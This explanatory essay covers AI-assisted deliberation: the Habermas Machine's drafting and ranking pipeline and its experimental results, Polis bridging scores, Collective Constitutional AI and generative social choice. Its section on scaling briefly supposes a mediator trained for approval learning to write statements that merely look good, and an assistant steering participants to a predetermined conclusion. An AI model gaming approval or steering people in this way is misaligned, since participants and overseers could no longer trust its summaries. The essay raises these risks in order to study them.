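# Can AI-Assisted Deliberation Yield Outcomes People Would Endorse on Reflection?

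## What does it mean to endorse an outcome on reflection?

In AI-assisted deliberation, people consider a question while an AI system questions them, informs them, summarises their views or drafts the group's conclusion. Human facilitators and note-takers do similar work in town meetings and citizens' assemblies. The result is often a short text, and the simplest way to judge it is to ask the participants whether they approve of it. But many political theorists want a result that people would still accept after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through, which is roughly what "endorse on reflection" means. The phrase covers several properties, and a result can have some of them without the others.

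Suppose a town asks a few dozen residents whether the country should lower its voting age to 16. Each resident writes a paragraph. An AI mediator, a system that reads a group's opinions and writes a statement of what the group shares, then drafts this: "We believe that 16-year-olds should vote in local elections, provided that schools teach them how government works." This is the group statement, the view that the process attributes to the group as a whole. In July 2025, the UK government announced plans to lower the voting age from 18 to 16, according to Jacobin's *Give 16-Year-Olds Something to Vote for, Not Just the Vote* (2026). *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) had already included the same question in its tests of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind.

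### First answers and considered views

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". So "I would rather lower the voting age to 16 than keep it at 18" is a preference, while "I like the idea of younger voters" is not yet one. People do not have a preference between every pair of options. For example, a resident may never have asked herself whether she would rather change the age for local elections or for all elections. Reflection uncovers something that was already there only if there is one answer she would find by thinking harder. There may instead be several answers she could reach, with nothing to settle which, or no answer, because the considerations on each side have no common measure.

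A first answer is what this resident tells a pollster who calls her at dinner. It is often poorly informed. In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, James Fishkin gives the standard explanation, which economists call rational ignorance. One opinion among millions has little effect, so a busy person has little reason to study the details of a policy. Her considered view is what she thinks after learning relevant facts and weighing arguments.

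A person's considered view may be the same as their first answer. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants talked with an AI system before they joined a group discussion. One of them strongly opposed Flock cameras (licence-plate readers that US police use) and gave the same rating before the conversation, after it and after the group discussion. But in the discussion this person weighed the lack of consent and the risk of abuse against the cameras' use in catching criminals and finding missing people, and asked what protections the public would need. By the end, the same opinion had more reasoning behind it. Whether a view is considered depends on how the person arrived at it, so counting changed minds will miss people like this one.

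### Counting preferences and exchanging reasons

To aggregate views is to turn many people's rankings, votes or judgments into one result, and an aggregation rule is the procedure that does it. The choice of rule can matter as much as the views. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example with seven voters and three options, and it fits the voting age well:

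| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Keep 18 | 16 for local elections | 16 for all elections |
| 2 | 16 for local elections | 16 for all elections | Keep 18 |
| 1 | 16 for all elections | 16 for local elections | Keep 18 |

If the town counts first choices, "keep 18" wins with four of the seven. If it applies the Borda count to the same rankings, giving two points for a first place and one for a second, the local option wins with nine points against eight for "keep 18".

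In deliberation, people weigh their views before anyone counts them. Fishkin traces the word to "weighing", and he takes the core of the process to be weighing competing arguments on their merits. For example, a resident who wants to keep the voting age at 18 hears from a 16-year-old who pays tax, the 16-year-old hears from a teacher who worries about pressure from parents, and each has to reply.

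These two activities correspond to two views of democracy, which Jon Elster (1986) contrasted in *The Market and the Forum* in terms theorists still use. In the first view, which he attributes to social choice theory (the mathematical study of aggregation), the people, options and preferences are fixed at the outset, and the task of politics is to find the best compromise between those preferences. Elster objects that people may not report what they really want, since some voting methods reward misreporting, and that what they really want may simply reflect what they could get. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes are sour because he cannot reach them. Similarly, a 16-year-old may have lost interest in voting because nobody was going to let her vote, in which case her indifference is a poor reason to deny her the vote.

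Both objections rest on the idea that voters make decisions for other people. When a citizen takes a position on the voting age, the people affected are entitled to ask her why. A shopper doesn't owe anyone a reason for picking one brand of tea over another, because her choice affects mostly herself.

On the second picture, which Elster associates with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, public discussion changes preferences instead of just collecting them. First, speakers in a public debate have to offer reasons that appeal to the common good, so nobody can say "lower the voting age because my party would gain seats". Second, people who keep offering such reasons are eventually moved by them. Elster calls this second step a psychological premise. One obvious defence of it is that people bring their beliefs into line with their words to escape the discomfort of hypocrisy. Elster sees a danger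 in this defence, because if people change their preferences only for that reason, the new preferences are no more their own than the old ones were.

In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) describes the deliberative position as the view that collective decisions get their legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning that leads to them, and that aggregation alone cannot provide it. The case for counting votes is still stronger than this suggests. Voting takes a few minutes, gives the cleaner and the barrister equal weight, and does not let a facilitator decide that a voter's reasons are not good enough. Elster, who is largely sympathetic to the deliberative view, concedes that the people who clear a high threshold for participation are disproportionately privileged.

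AI mediators combine counting people's preferences with helping to transform them. The Habermas Machine predicts how each participant would rank a set of draft statements and counts the predictions as votes, then invites participants to criticise the winning draft. Revel and Pénigaud think most AI-based tools for democracy still focus on counting, because they infer preferences and are not designed to transform them. They describe the Habermas Machine as a first step towards transforming preferences.

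### Immediate, lasting and idealised endorsement

Immediate endorsement is approval of a result at the end of the process that produced it, and it is easy to measure. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants answered the question "do you personally agree with this statement?" during a session with about 15 minutes for each topic.

Lasting endorsement is approval that survives time, new information and knowledge of how the result came about. Suppose a resident approves the draft on voting age mainly because of its clause about schools. Two days later, she learns that the local schools have no money for lessons on government and no plan to find any. Or she learns that the AI system wrote dozens of drafts and picked the one it predicted people like her would accept. This second discovery may not bother her, since a good human mediator also thinks about what people will accept, or she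 may feel manipulated. If she withdraws her approval in either case, her endorsement was immediate but not lasting.

Idealised endorsement is approval that a person would give under conditions better than any real ones, such as full information and unlimited time. A statement can have lasting endorsement and still fail this test. The residents might stand by their draft for ten years, but only because none of them ever sees evidence, from places that lowered the age long ago, that would have changed their minds. A proposal can also pass the test even though people reject it. The group might vote down a proposal for all elections because a party they dislike suggested it first, although every one of them would accept it under those ideal conditions.

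Nobody can survey people under ideal conditions, so evidence about idealised endorsement is always indirect. It also depends on first deciding which conditions count as better, such as whether the ideal judge of the voting age should know only the statistics or also what it is like to be 16 and have a vote. Some proposals rely heavily on idealised endorsement. The best known in AI is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

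### Wording, decision and procedure

Two residents who both tick "agree" under a draft statement may be agreeing to different things. One may think the statement fairly describes the position the group has reached, while the other may want Parliament to pass the proposed law.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, rely on this difference when they explain what an AI mediator is for. They take the notion of common ground from linguistics, where it means propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. A resident can consistently accept the draft in this sense and vote against the change the following week. People can also approve a statement because it is too vague to dispute. If the mediator had written "young people deserve a say in their future", nearly everyone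 might have signed, and the town would have learned almost nothing about residents' views on the voting age. Tessler and colleagues see this as a particular danger in large groups, where a system that aims for endorsement might produce short, bland statements.

People can also endorse a procedure separately from its outcome. People who lose an election usually accept the result because they accept the process that produced it. Tessler and colleagues use the term "meta-consensus" for the same attitude toward deliberation, where participants treat an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they don't fully agree with its content. Conversely, Weinberg describes a resident who carefully writes out her views, then finds that an AI summary has left them out or reported a consensus she never joined. Even if she likes the recommended policy, she has good reason to think the process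 failed her.

The 2024 rating question measured immediate endorsement of wording. Participants in the same experiments often said they liked the process, which is immediate endorsement of the procedure. Neither finding shows that the same people would endorse an actual change in the law a year later, and Tessler and colleagues do not claim that it does. They treat the AI system's output as a proposal for people to criticise, approve or reject, and they leave open whether people need the trust that grows in face-to-face discussion to accept a result over the long term.

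### From deliberative polls to language models

George Gallup, the American pioneer of opinion polling, hoped that newspapers, radio and polls together would recreate the town meeting, as if the whole nation were in one great room. In *Nation in a Room*, Fishkin answers that the room is so big that often nobody is listening. According to Participedia, an online record of participation projects, he proposed the deliberative poll as a remedy in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1988.

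Deliberative Polling aims to find out what the public would want done if it could consider an issue under good conditions. Organisers survey a random sample of the public in confidence, then give participants briefing materials with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, checked by a board whose members hold opposing views. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups with a trained moderator, question competing experts, and then fill in a confidential questionnaire again. The confidentiality is meant to limit pressure to conform, which Fishkin considers a serious fault of juries. Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts over 150 of these polls in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. Japan's government sponsored one on energy after the Fukushima disaster, and South Korea used one in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors.

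Revel and Pénigaud call the argument for deliberative polls "fundamentally counterfactual", since the result represents a better-informed public that does not exist. They are right, but the counterfactual is modest, because Fishkin asks for good conditions, or the best practical version of them, rather than perfect knowledge. A deliberative poll records what real people think at the end of a well-prepared discussion. What the whole public would think has to be inferred from that, and any claim about what people would think under ideal conditions needs a separate argument.

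A deliberative poll has two limits that later tools try to overcome. Participants choose among options that somebody else has written, and the format is hard to extend to very large groups. Pol.is, a platform that Colin Megill launched in 2014 and that Taiwan used to consult the public on rules for Uber, eased the first limit by letting participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Large language models eased it further, because they can process whole paragraphs from many people and compose a new text in response. On our question, a deliberative poll would report what share of residents favour 16 after discussion, whereas an AI mediator can return a compromise about local elections and schools that no resident had written down. AI mediators also ease the second limit. *Habermolt* (2026) estimates that they can handle hundreds or thousands of opinions, but notes that each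 participant must still read, write and come back, so human attention still limits the scale.

More recent work uses the models to support reflection itself. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, most of the people who talked with the AI system beforehand reported that it was neutral, that it helped them think more carefully and that they felt in control. They gave these ratings at the end of the study, so the ratings again measure immediate endorsement, in this case of a procedure.

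### Public decisions and the values of AI systems

Governments have begun to use such tools. Weinberg's examples include Engaged California, a state programme that first dealt with rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and Fort Collins, Colorado, where AI-enabled analysis helped the city work through more than 4,000 long responses on a disputed land-use issue. An official who receives a summary from one of these tools has to decide how much weight to give it. She learns little more from people's first answers than from an ordinary poll, but she has a much better reason to act on the summary, and a better defence when the losing side complains, if it reports views that people will still hold once they see the drawbacks.

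The same methods also inform the design of AI systems. Weinberg mentions the alignment assemblies of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and experiments by the AI company Anthropic with "collective constitutional AI", in which members of the public help write the principles used to train a language model. Revel and Pénigaud note a more ambitious proposal to simulate citizens' assemblies and align powerful AI systems with the results.

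The gap between a principle's wording and the decisions made under it is especially wide here. A participant approves a sentence such as "the AI should respect people's autonomy", and the trained system then applies it in many conversations she never foresaw, with people who took no part in the deliberation. Fishkin argues that public values in general soon become slogans without a context in which to apply them, and that people can weigh them only when a particular choice forces a trade-off. Someone who endorsed the sentence might well reject what the system does under it when a 16-year-old asks for help hiding an illness from her parents.

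## How does an AI mediator find a statement that a group will endorse?

A group that disagrees about an issue such as the voting age could in principle endorse any of thousands of different statements. A language model can draft dozens of them in seconds, but people don't want to read and rank that many. The Habermas Machine therefore uses one model to write drafts and another to predict how people would rank them, so that people read only the few drafts predicted to rank highest. Its 2022 predecessor worked in much the same way but used a simpler method to choose the winners.

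### Adding up approval

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked 3,211 people in the UK for short written opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, used the opinions of a small group to write 16 candidate statements. A preference model then scored each candidate for each participant, based on that participant's written opinion. A formula combined these scores into a group score for each candidate, and the candidate with the highest score was chosen.

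Economists call such a formula a social welfare function. A utilitarian welfare function takes the average of everyone's scores, so a big gain for some people can outweigh a loss for others. A Rawlsian one, after the philosopher John Rawls, considers only the lowest score, which means that it picks whichever draft the unhappiest person minds least. Suppose five residents would give two drafts on the voting age these invented approval scores, from 1 to 7:

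| Draft | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Ed | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 for all elections | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5.6 | 1 |
| 16 for local elections, with lessons in schools | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4 |

The utilitarian function picks "16 for all elections", which Ed can't stand. Because of Ed's score, the Rawlsian function picks the local compromise, which the other four residents like less.

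Bakker and colleagues treated the two functions as the ends of one family. If u₁ to uₙ are the participants' scores, the group's score is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

where α sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. At α = 0 this is the ordinary average. Low scores weigh more as α grows, and in the limit only the lowest one counts. At α = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores) takes the formula's place. The geometric means in the table are about 4.60 for all elections and 4.78 for local ones, so even this moderate aversion to inequality is enough to protect Ed.

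In the experiments, though, neither average approval nor the approval of the least satisfied participant differed reliably between welfare functions. A welfare function can only choose among the drafts it is given. A plausible reason for the result is that the model wrote every draft from the whole group's opinions, so most were already compromises and drafts as lopsided as "16 for all elections" seldom came up.

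Participants preferred the system's statements to those of an ordinary prompted Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. In groups that started out divided, 40.8% of rounds produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The team also tested whether the system was just writing pleasant generalities by secretly leaving some participants' opinions out of the prompt. Those participants agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. So the statements depended on what particular people had written.

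### A simulated election

Averaging scores assumes that Ana's 7 and Ed's 1 are on the same scale, which is doubtful, and it rewards people who exaggerate. Tessler and colleagues name both drawbacks in their 2026 assessment. Their 2024 system, the Habermas Machine, uses rankings instead, but rankings don't show how strongly people feel. Four of the five residents in the table rank "16 for all elections" first, so it wins any majority vote between the two drafts, even though Ed strongly objects to it.

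The system takes its name from Habermas's proposal that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree, although Volpe (2025), whose argument *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises, objects that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. A round on one question goes like this:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words, usually with some reasons.
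2. The generative model takes in the question and all the opinions, and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. The preference model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates, given what that participant wrote.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as ballots, using the Schulze method, a ranked voting rule under which near-identical drafts can't split the vote. It repeats the process to get several winners, normally four.
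5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of that statement. The system generates revised statements from the critiques, the opinions and the earlier winner, and the participants rank these as well.
7. The participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The system produces 64 drafts in four sets of 16, keeps one from each set, and discards the other 60 purely on predictions. People make the final choice, but only from the four drafts the system kept. They never speak to one another. Professional mediators call this caucus mediation, in which the mediator meets each party privately and then makes a proposal to all of them.

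In one session described in *habermas machine*, an explainer based on the study's supplementary materials, a group of five considered whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement was mostly against compulsion. It also included an idea that no participant had raised, that the government should invest in non-coercive ways of increasing turnout. By the end, four of the five thought the government should not fine people for failing to vote. The fifth still disagreed, and had stopped contributing by the critique stage. A human mediator might well have suggested the same compromise, but the members of this group were approving an idea that came from a language model, in a statement that began as a summary of their own views.

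### What the two models learned from

Both models started as versions of Chinchilla. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter generative model on statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality, together with the opinions and critiques behind them. These data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who had discussed 1,630 questions. The team asked people to rate the quality of the argument regardless of their own opinion.

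The team trained the preference model, which is much smaller at 1.4 billion parameters, on participants' rankings. They broke each ranking into pairs (this person put statement A above statement B) and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores. If a person's scores for two statements are r(A) and r(B), the probability that she prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

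When the team removed parts of the system to test their effects, the simulated election mattered most for endorsement. They also prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger model from 2024, to predict people's rankings, and it did worse than the small model. Both systems are now old, so we can learn little from this about what a current model could do, but the result suggests that data on how people actually ranked statements mattered more than model size.

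### Against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 with a total of 5,734 UK residents. To compare the system with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the AI system's. The other five members then read one statement from each source and preferred the AI system's 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

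This is a modest lead over people who were new to the job. The AI system's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed its statements more after the team controlled for length. The comparison left out the critique stage, so it covers only first attempts.

The team also asked 155 outside raters to judge the statements. The raters found the AI system's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express just the writer's own opinion. The article's summary also lists perceived fairness among the advantages. But the ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether a statement fairly summarised the opinions or included the minority's view. So the AI system's statements seem to have been better written, but there is little evidence here that the system was fairer than a human with the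 same task.

The critiques improved the results. Three further sets of participants (1,692 people in 349 groups) chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might simply have valued a statement more after working on it, so the team had 245 new participants write critiques and then compare statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received those critiques. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

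### Changes of opinion within groups

Before and after each session, participants also rated their agreement with a plain position such as "taxes are too high". The team measured how united each group was by the difference between the shares of the group on each side. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 percentage points and a four-to-one split scores 60, so one person joining the majority adds 40. After AI mediation, the score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to roughly one person, on net, joining the majority for every five questions a group discussed. In the first set of participants, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

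Groups probably converged because they had a shared draft to consider, whether an AI or a human wrote it. When another 372 participants only read and rated one another's opinions, with no group statement, agreement in their groups did not change. An exploratory analysis found that groups also converged in rounds where a human mediator's statement won.

Participants' reports suggest a smaller change. In 60.3% of rounds they said that their view had not changed, and in 30.1% that it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two thirds of rounds they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original paragraph did. A person can prefer the group statement without having reconsidered anything, because a polished version of what they already think can easily express it better than a paragraph they wrote in five minutes.

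Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. They used an encoder, a model that converts text into a long list of numbers, to place "yes" and "no" answers to each question in a numerical space. They then drew a line between the two kinds of answer and measured a text's stance by its position along that line. On average, 29% of a group's members held the minority position. The initial statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching that share, and the statements revised after critiques gave them 0.36. Presumably a first draft that leans towards the majority draws more complaints from the minority, and the mediator addresses these when it revises the statement.

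The measure is rough, since a paragraph's place on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how people rated the position. While the text shifted towards the minority, opinion tended to shift towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority. People may find it easier to give way once a statement includes their objection. That would be good if the other side's reasons convinced them, but less so if they just felt heard. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

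### A representative sample and a test for bias

Most of the 5,734 participants came from an online research platform. Only 200 were a representative sample, whom the Sortition Foundation recruited to match the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in deliberation, incorrectly describes all 5,734 as representative. The 200 took part in a virtual citizens' assembly with three weekly one-hour sessions, but without the expert testimony and fact-finding stage that such assemblies normally include. Endorsement was about as high as before, and division fell again.

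All the groups in the assembly discussed the same nine questions, so the team could check whether opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. They found some evidence that it did on five questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%, but opinion on Brexit did not change.

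If many groups shift the same way after using the same AI system, the system may be pushing them. Tessler and colleagues therefore counted how many of each group's statements fell on the "agree" side of that group's own median opinion, and tested whether groups with more such statements moved further towards agreement. The estimated effect was positive but too small to distinguish from chance (P = 0.152). They conclude that bias in the model did not drive the shifts. The result is evidence against a large, simple slant, but the test could have missed a smaller one. The measure also records only whether a statement leans for or against, so it would miss a statement that framed the question in a loaded way or left out an awkward argument.

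### What the participants endorsed

All the approval ratings in these experiments measure immediate endorsement, because people gave them minutes after the statement appeared. The assembly ran for three weeks but took up three new questions each week, so nobody went back to an earlier statement to see whether approval had lasted. No group had more than five people. No council or parliament was going to act on the statements, so participants had no particular reason to look for any clause that would cost them money.

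Participants also knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. In a letter to *Science*, described in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise the concern that people judged the process favourably because they took the AI system to be objective. They argue that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices, such as how the system ranks statements. If so, people's endorsement might not last once they understood the system. Researchers could settle this fairly cheaply by explaining to half of the participants how the preference model filters the drafts, then asking everyone whether they still agree.

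A critique in Communications of the ACM notes that the study also did not measure how participants' attitudes towards each other changed, for example whether they came to respect or trust people on the other side. Those attitudes may not matter much when nobody has to act on the statement, but they could matter a great deal if the same five people had to carry it out.

### The trilemma and groups of a thousand

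In 2026, Tessler and colleagues assessed the method against what Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. It is hard for a democracy to achieve political equality (everyone's voice counts the same), inclusion (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (people think the issue through) all at once. A general election offers equality and inclusion with little deliberation. An online forum can offer inclusion and deliberation, but organised interests may dominate it. A deliberative poll offers equality and deliberation, but only to the few hundred people in the room.

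The preference model is a bigger problem for equality than the voting rule, which anyone can inspect. If the model makes more mistakes about people who write in non-standard English, the simulated election will use inaccurate ballots for them without their knowing. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. They also note that the 2024 system prevented exact duplicates among the candidate statements but did not ensure that they covered the group's range of views.

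Deliberation is what the Habermas Machine helps with least. It doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. The 2026 assessment proposes adding an AI assistant that would inform participants from vetted sources or help them put their views into words, but warns that the assistant could also lead them to a predetermined conclusion.

The paper presents inclusion as the most promising area. The amount of text that leading models can take in at once grew roughly a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, so a model could now process a thousand opinions together. But nobody could easily check the result. A participant in a group of five can read the other four paragraphs and see whether the statement is faithful to them. With a thousand paragraphs, she can't tell whether the statement rests on opinions that the model made up. Training a system to win approval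 then becomes risky, because it may learn to produce statements that merely look good. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising work that people can't fully check.

One approach is to have other AI models criticise the statement and point out possible flaws to people. Tessler and colleagues see more promise in hierarchical aggregation. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system finds a statement for each table, combines these statements in clusters of ten, and then combines the ten results into one. At each level, people can compare a statement with the ten texts it is based on.

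This would make each step easier to check, but errors can build up between levels. In the extreme case, where every stage simply follows its majority, a position could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 residents. The Habermas Machine gives minorities more weight than that, at least in groups of five. But from the second level on, it would be working from statements instead of people's own words, and an objection left out at the tables would be lost unless residents could also criticise the later drafts. The researchers say that the approach needs testing in real settings.

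They also point out that the system assumes people write what they really think. Participants who used it repeatedly might learn to game it. For example, someone who noticed that critiques move the statement towards the minority's view would have a reason to exaggerate her objections.

### Evidence since 2024

No independent team appears to have repeated the Habermas Machine experiments, and no government appears to have used the machine's full procedure to make a public decision. The closest recent test concerns disputes between individuals. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, gave participants in a dispute an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human ones did, and suggested more trade-offs. There was also weaker, marginally significant evidence that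 they helped people find deals that left both sides better off. This fits the 2024 finding that an AI system can match or beat inexperienced humans. But these mediators were trying to settle a live dispute, so we can't tell from this study whether the Habermas Machine's results would replicate.

Scale also depends on how many people are willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study asked about willingness without showing people any real output, so some of them might change their minds after a session. If they don't, the sceptics will stay away, and the statement will express the common ground of those who trust the technology. Public bodies would have to notice and correct for this, but Weinberg thinks democratic institutions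 do not yet have the capacity to govern such deliberation.

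## What can a system collect and return besides one agreed statement?

Deliberation systems are built on different ideas of representation. The Habermas Machine takes in paragraphs and returns a single text. Other systems collect votes on short statements, or the values behind people's choices, and some return several statements that contradict one another. When a group is badly split, an official may learn more from seeing where the camps overlap, or from reading each camp's position in full, than from a compromise written by a model.

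### Statements that opposing groups both approve

On Polis, participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, estimates the missing votes, and reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together. It then divides the map into clusters, so nobody has to declare which camp they belong to. *Opinion Groups*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, describes these clusters as subsets of participants who tend to agree with each other.

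Polis ranks statements by a score called group-aware consensus, which is the product of the groups' agreement rates. If a share p₁ of the first group agrees with a statement, p₂ of the second, and so on up to the last group m, then

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

Suppose Polis finds a group of 80 residents who mostly oppose a lower voting age and a group of 20 who mostly support it, with these invented results:

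| Statement | Agree, of the 80 | Agree, of the 20 | Agree, overall | Product | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the voting age at 18 | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 | 20% |
| Schools should teach how elections work | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 60% |
| Review the voting age in five years | 95% | 50% | 86% | 0.475 | 50% |

"Keep the voting age at 18" has the support of 76% of residents but loses to the statement about schools, which has 60%. Statements that win support across a divide like this are called "bridging" statements. Some researchers measure bridging by the lowest group's support rate instead of the product of the groups' rates, which can change the winner. The five-year review wins by the product because near-unanimous support in the large group makes up for lukewarm support in the small one, but the statement about schools wins by the lowest rate.

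Both measures ignore the size of the groups, so one person among the 20 moves her group's rate as much as four people among the 80 move theirs. The Computational Democracy Project intends this, so that a single small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring well even if every other group supports it. But a small group can't make its own proposal score well without support from the other groups. If all 20 supporters want votes at 16 and only 15% of the other group agree, that statement scores 0.15 and ranks too low to be noticed. A minority is also protected only if it shows up as a cluster. If residents with disabilities, for example, are spread across both groups, their shared objection lowers each group's rate by only a few points.

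*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested the common worry that bridging favours empty statements. In Polis data with two opinion groups, it found that highly ambiguous statements did not win over the opposing side and made initial supporters less enthusiastic. Perhaps people in a live dispute distrust a vague proposal because they can imagine the other side deciding later what it means. The finding may not carry over to subjects on which people have not formed settled opposing groups.

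Voting on Polis also involves very little discussion. A resident can agree with forty statements without hearing anyone's reasons. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a remedy that researchers tried with vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project. Workshop participants voted on the statements that had divided online voters, discussed them, and then voted again. Polis may be more useful for choosing what a group should discuss, as it was here, than for deciding the outcome.

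### A constitution from public votes

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used Polis to write rules for a language model. The project, by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, builds on constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles. Anthropic had compiled its own list from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Here, 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, proposed the principles and voted on them. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because earlier pilots without the screen had data problems.

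Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", reasoning that the model had no means of reporting anything. The researchers then ranked the rest by group-aware consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged similar statements and rewrote each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

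*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is "a kind of rule by the majority". That is too harsh a description of the voting rule. The cut-off score was 0.723, and Polis had found two opinion groups, so every principle included had an estimated approval of at least 72% in both groups, and about 85% in each if they approved equally. The objection is stronger when applied to what the rule excluded. A principle that mattered a great deal to one group and little to the other could not enter the constitution, whatever the reasons for it.

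Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half and put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models scored about the same on language and mathematics, and human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. It was also slightly worse at reproducing Americans' political opinions, at every point from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers attribute this to the public's request for impartiality, which led the model to decline to give an opinion more often. If they are right, following the public's wishes made the model less representative of Americans' political opinions.

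It is much less clear that the model followed each principle. Huang and colleagues say that they had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that researchers had yet to investigate it. Participants also voted on each statement separately. If "protect free speech" and "never say anything hurtful" both get enough votes, the votes don't settle what the model should do when the two conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. The votes are therefore decent evidence of immediate endorsement of about 95 ideas, but very little evidence about how the model behaved as a result.

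### Several statements instead of one

Bridging discards whatever the groups disagree about. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system meant to keep it by returning a slate, a short list of statements that each represent an equal share of the participants. If 100 residents get a slate of five, each statement should represent 20 of them.

The guarantee they aim for has the name "balanced justified representation". There are n people and k statements, and the system assigns each person to one statement, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down if the division isn't exact). The slate fails if someone can point to all of the following:

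- a group of at least n/k people;
- some statement, on the slate or not, that every member of the group would rate at or above a certain level;
- the fact that every member rates her own assigned statement below that level.

The second condition covers every statement anyone could write, so a slate can't pass just because nobody drafted a better statement. But the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose exactly 20 residents would give "16 for all elections" the top rating, and 19 of them end up with statements they like less. If the 20th has a statement she gives the top rating, the condition isn't violated. A group of 19 is too small for the condition to protect.

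Like the Habermas Machine, the system combines a preference model with a generative model, but its generative model writes each statement for only part of the group. To fill a slate of five statements for 100 people, it first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

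If both models were perfect, this procedure would always satisfy the guarantee. If it failed, there would be 20 people who would all rate some statement at 5 or more but who all ended up with statements they rate below 5. When the system picked a statement for the first of them to be set aside, all 20 were still in the pool, so a statement existed that 20 people in the pool would rate at 5 or more. The system picks the statement with the highest 20th rating, so all 20 people assigned to the one it picked must rate it at 5 or more. They include that first person, which contradicts the assumption that everyone in the group ended up with a statement they rate below 5.

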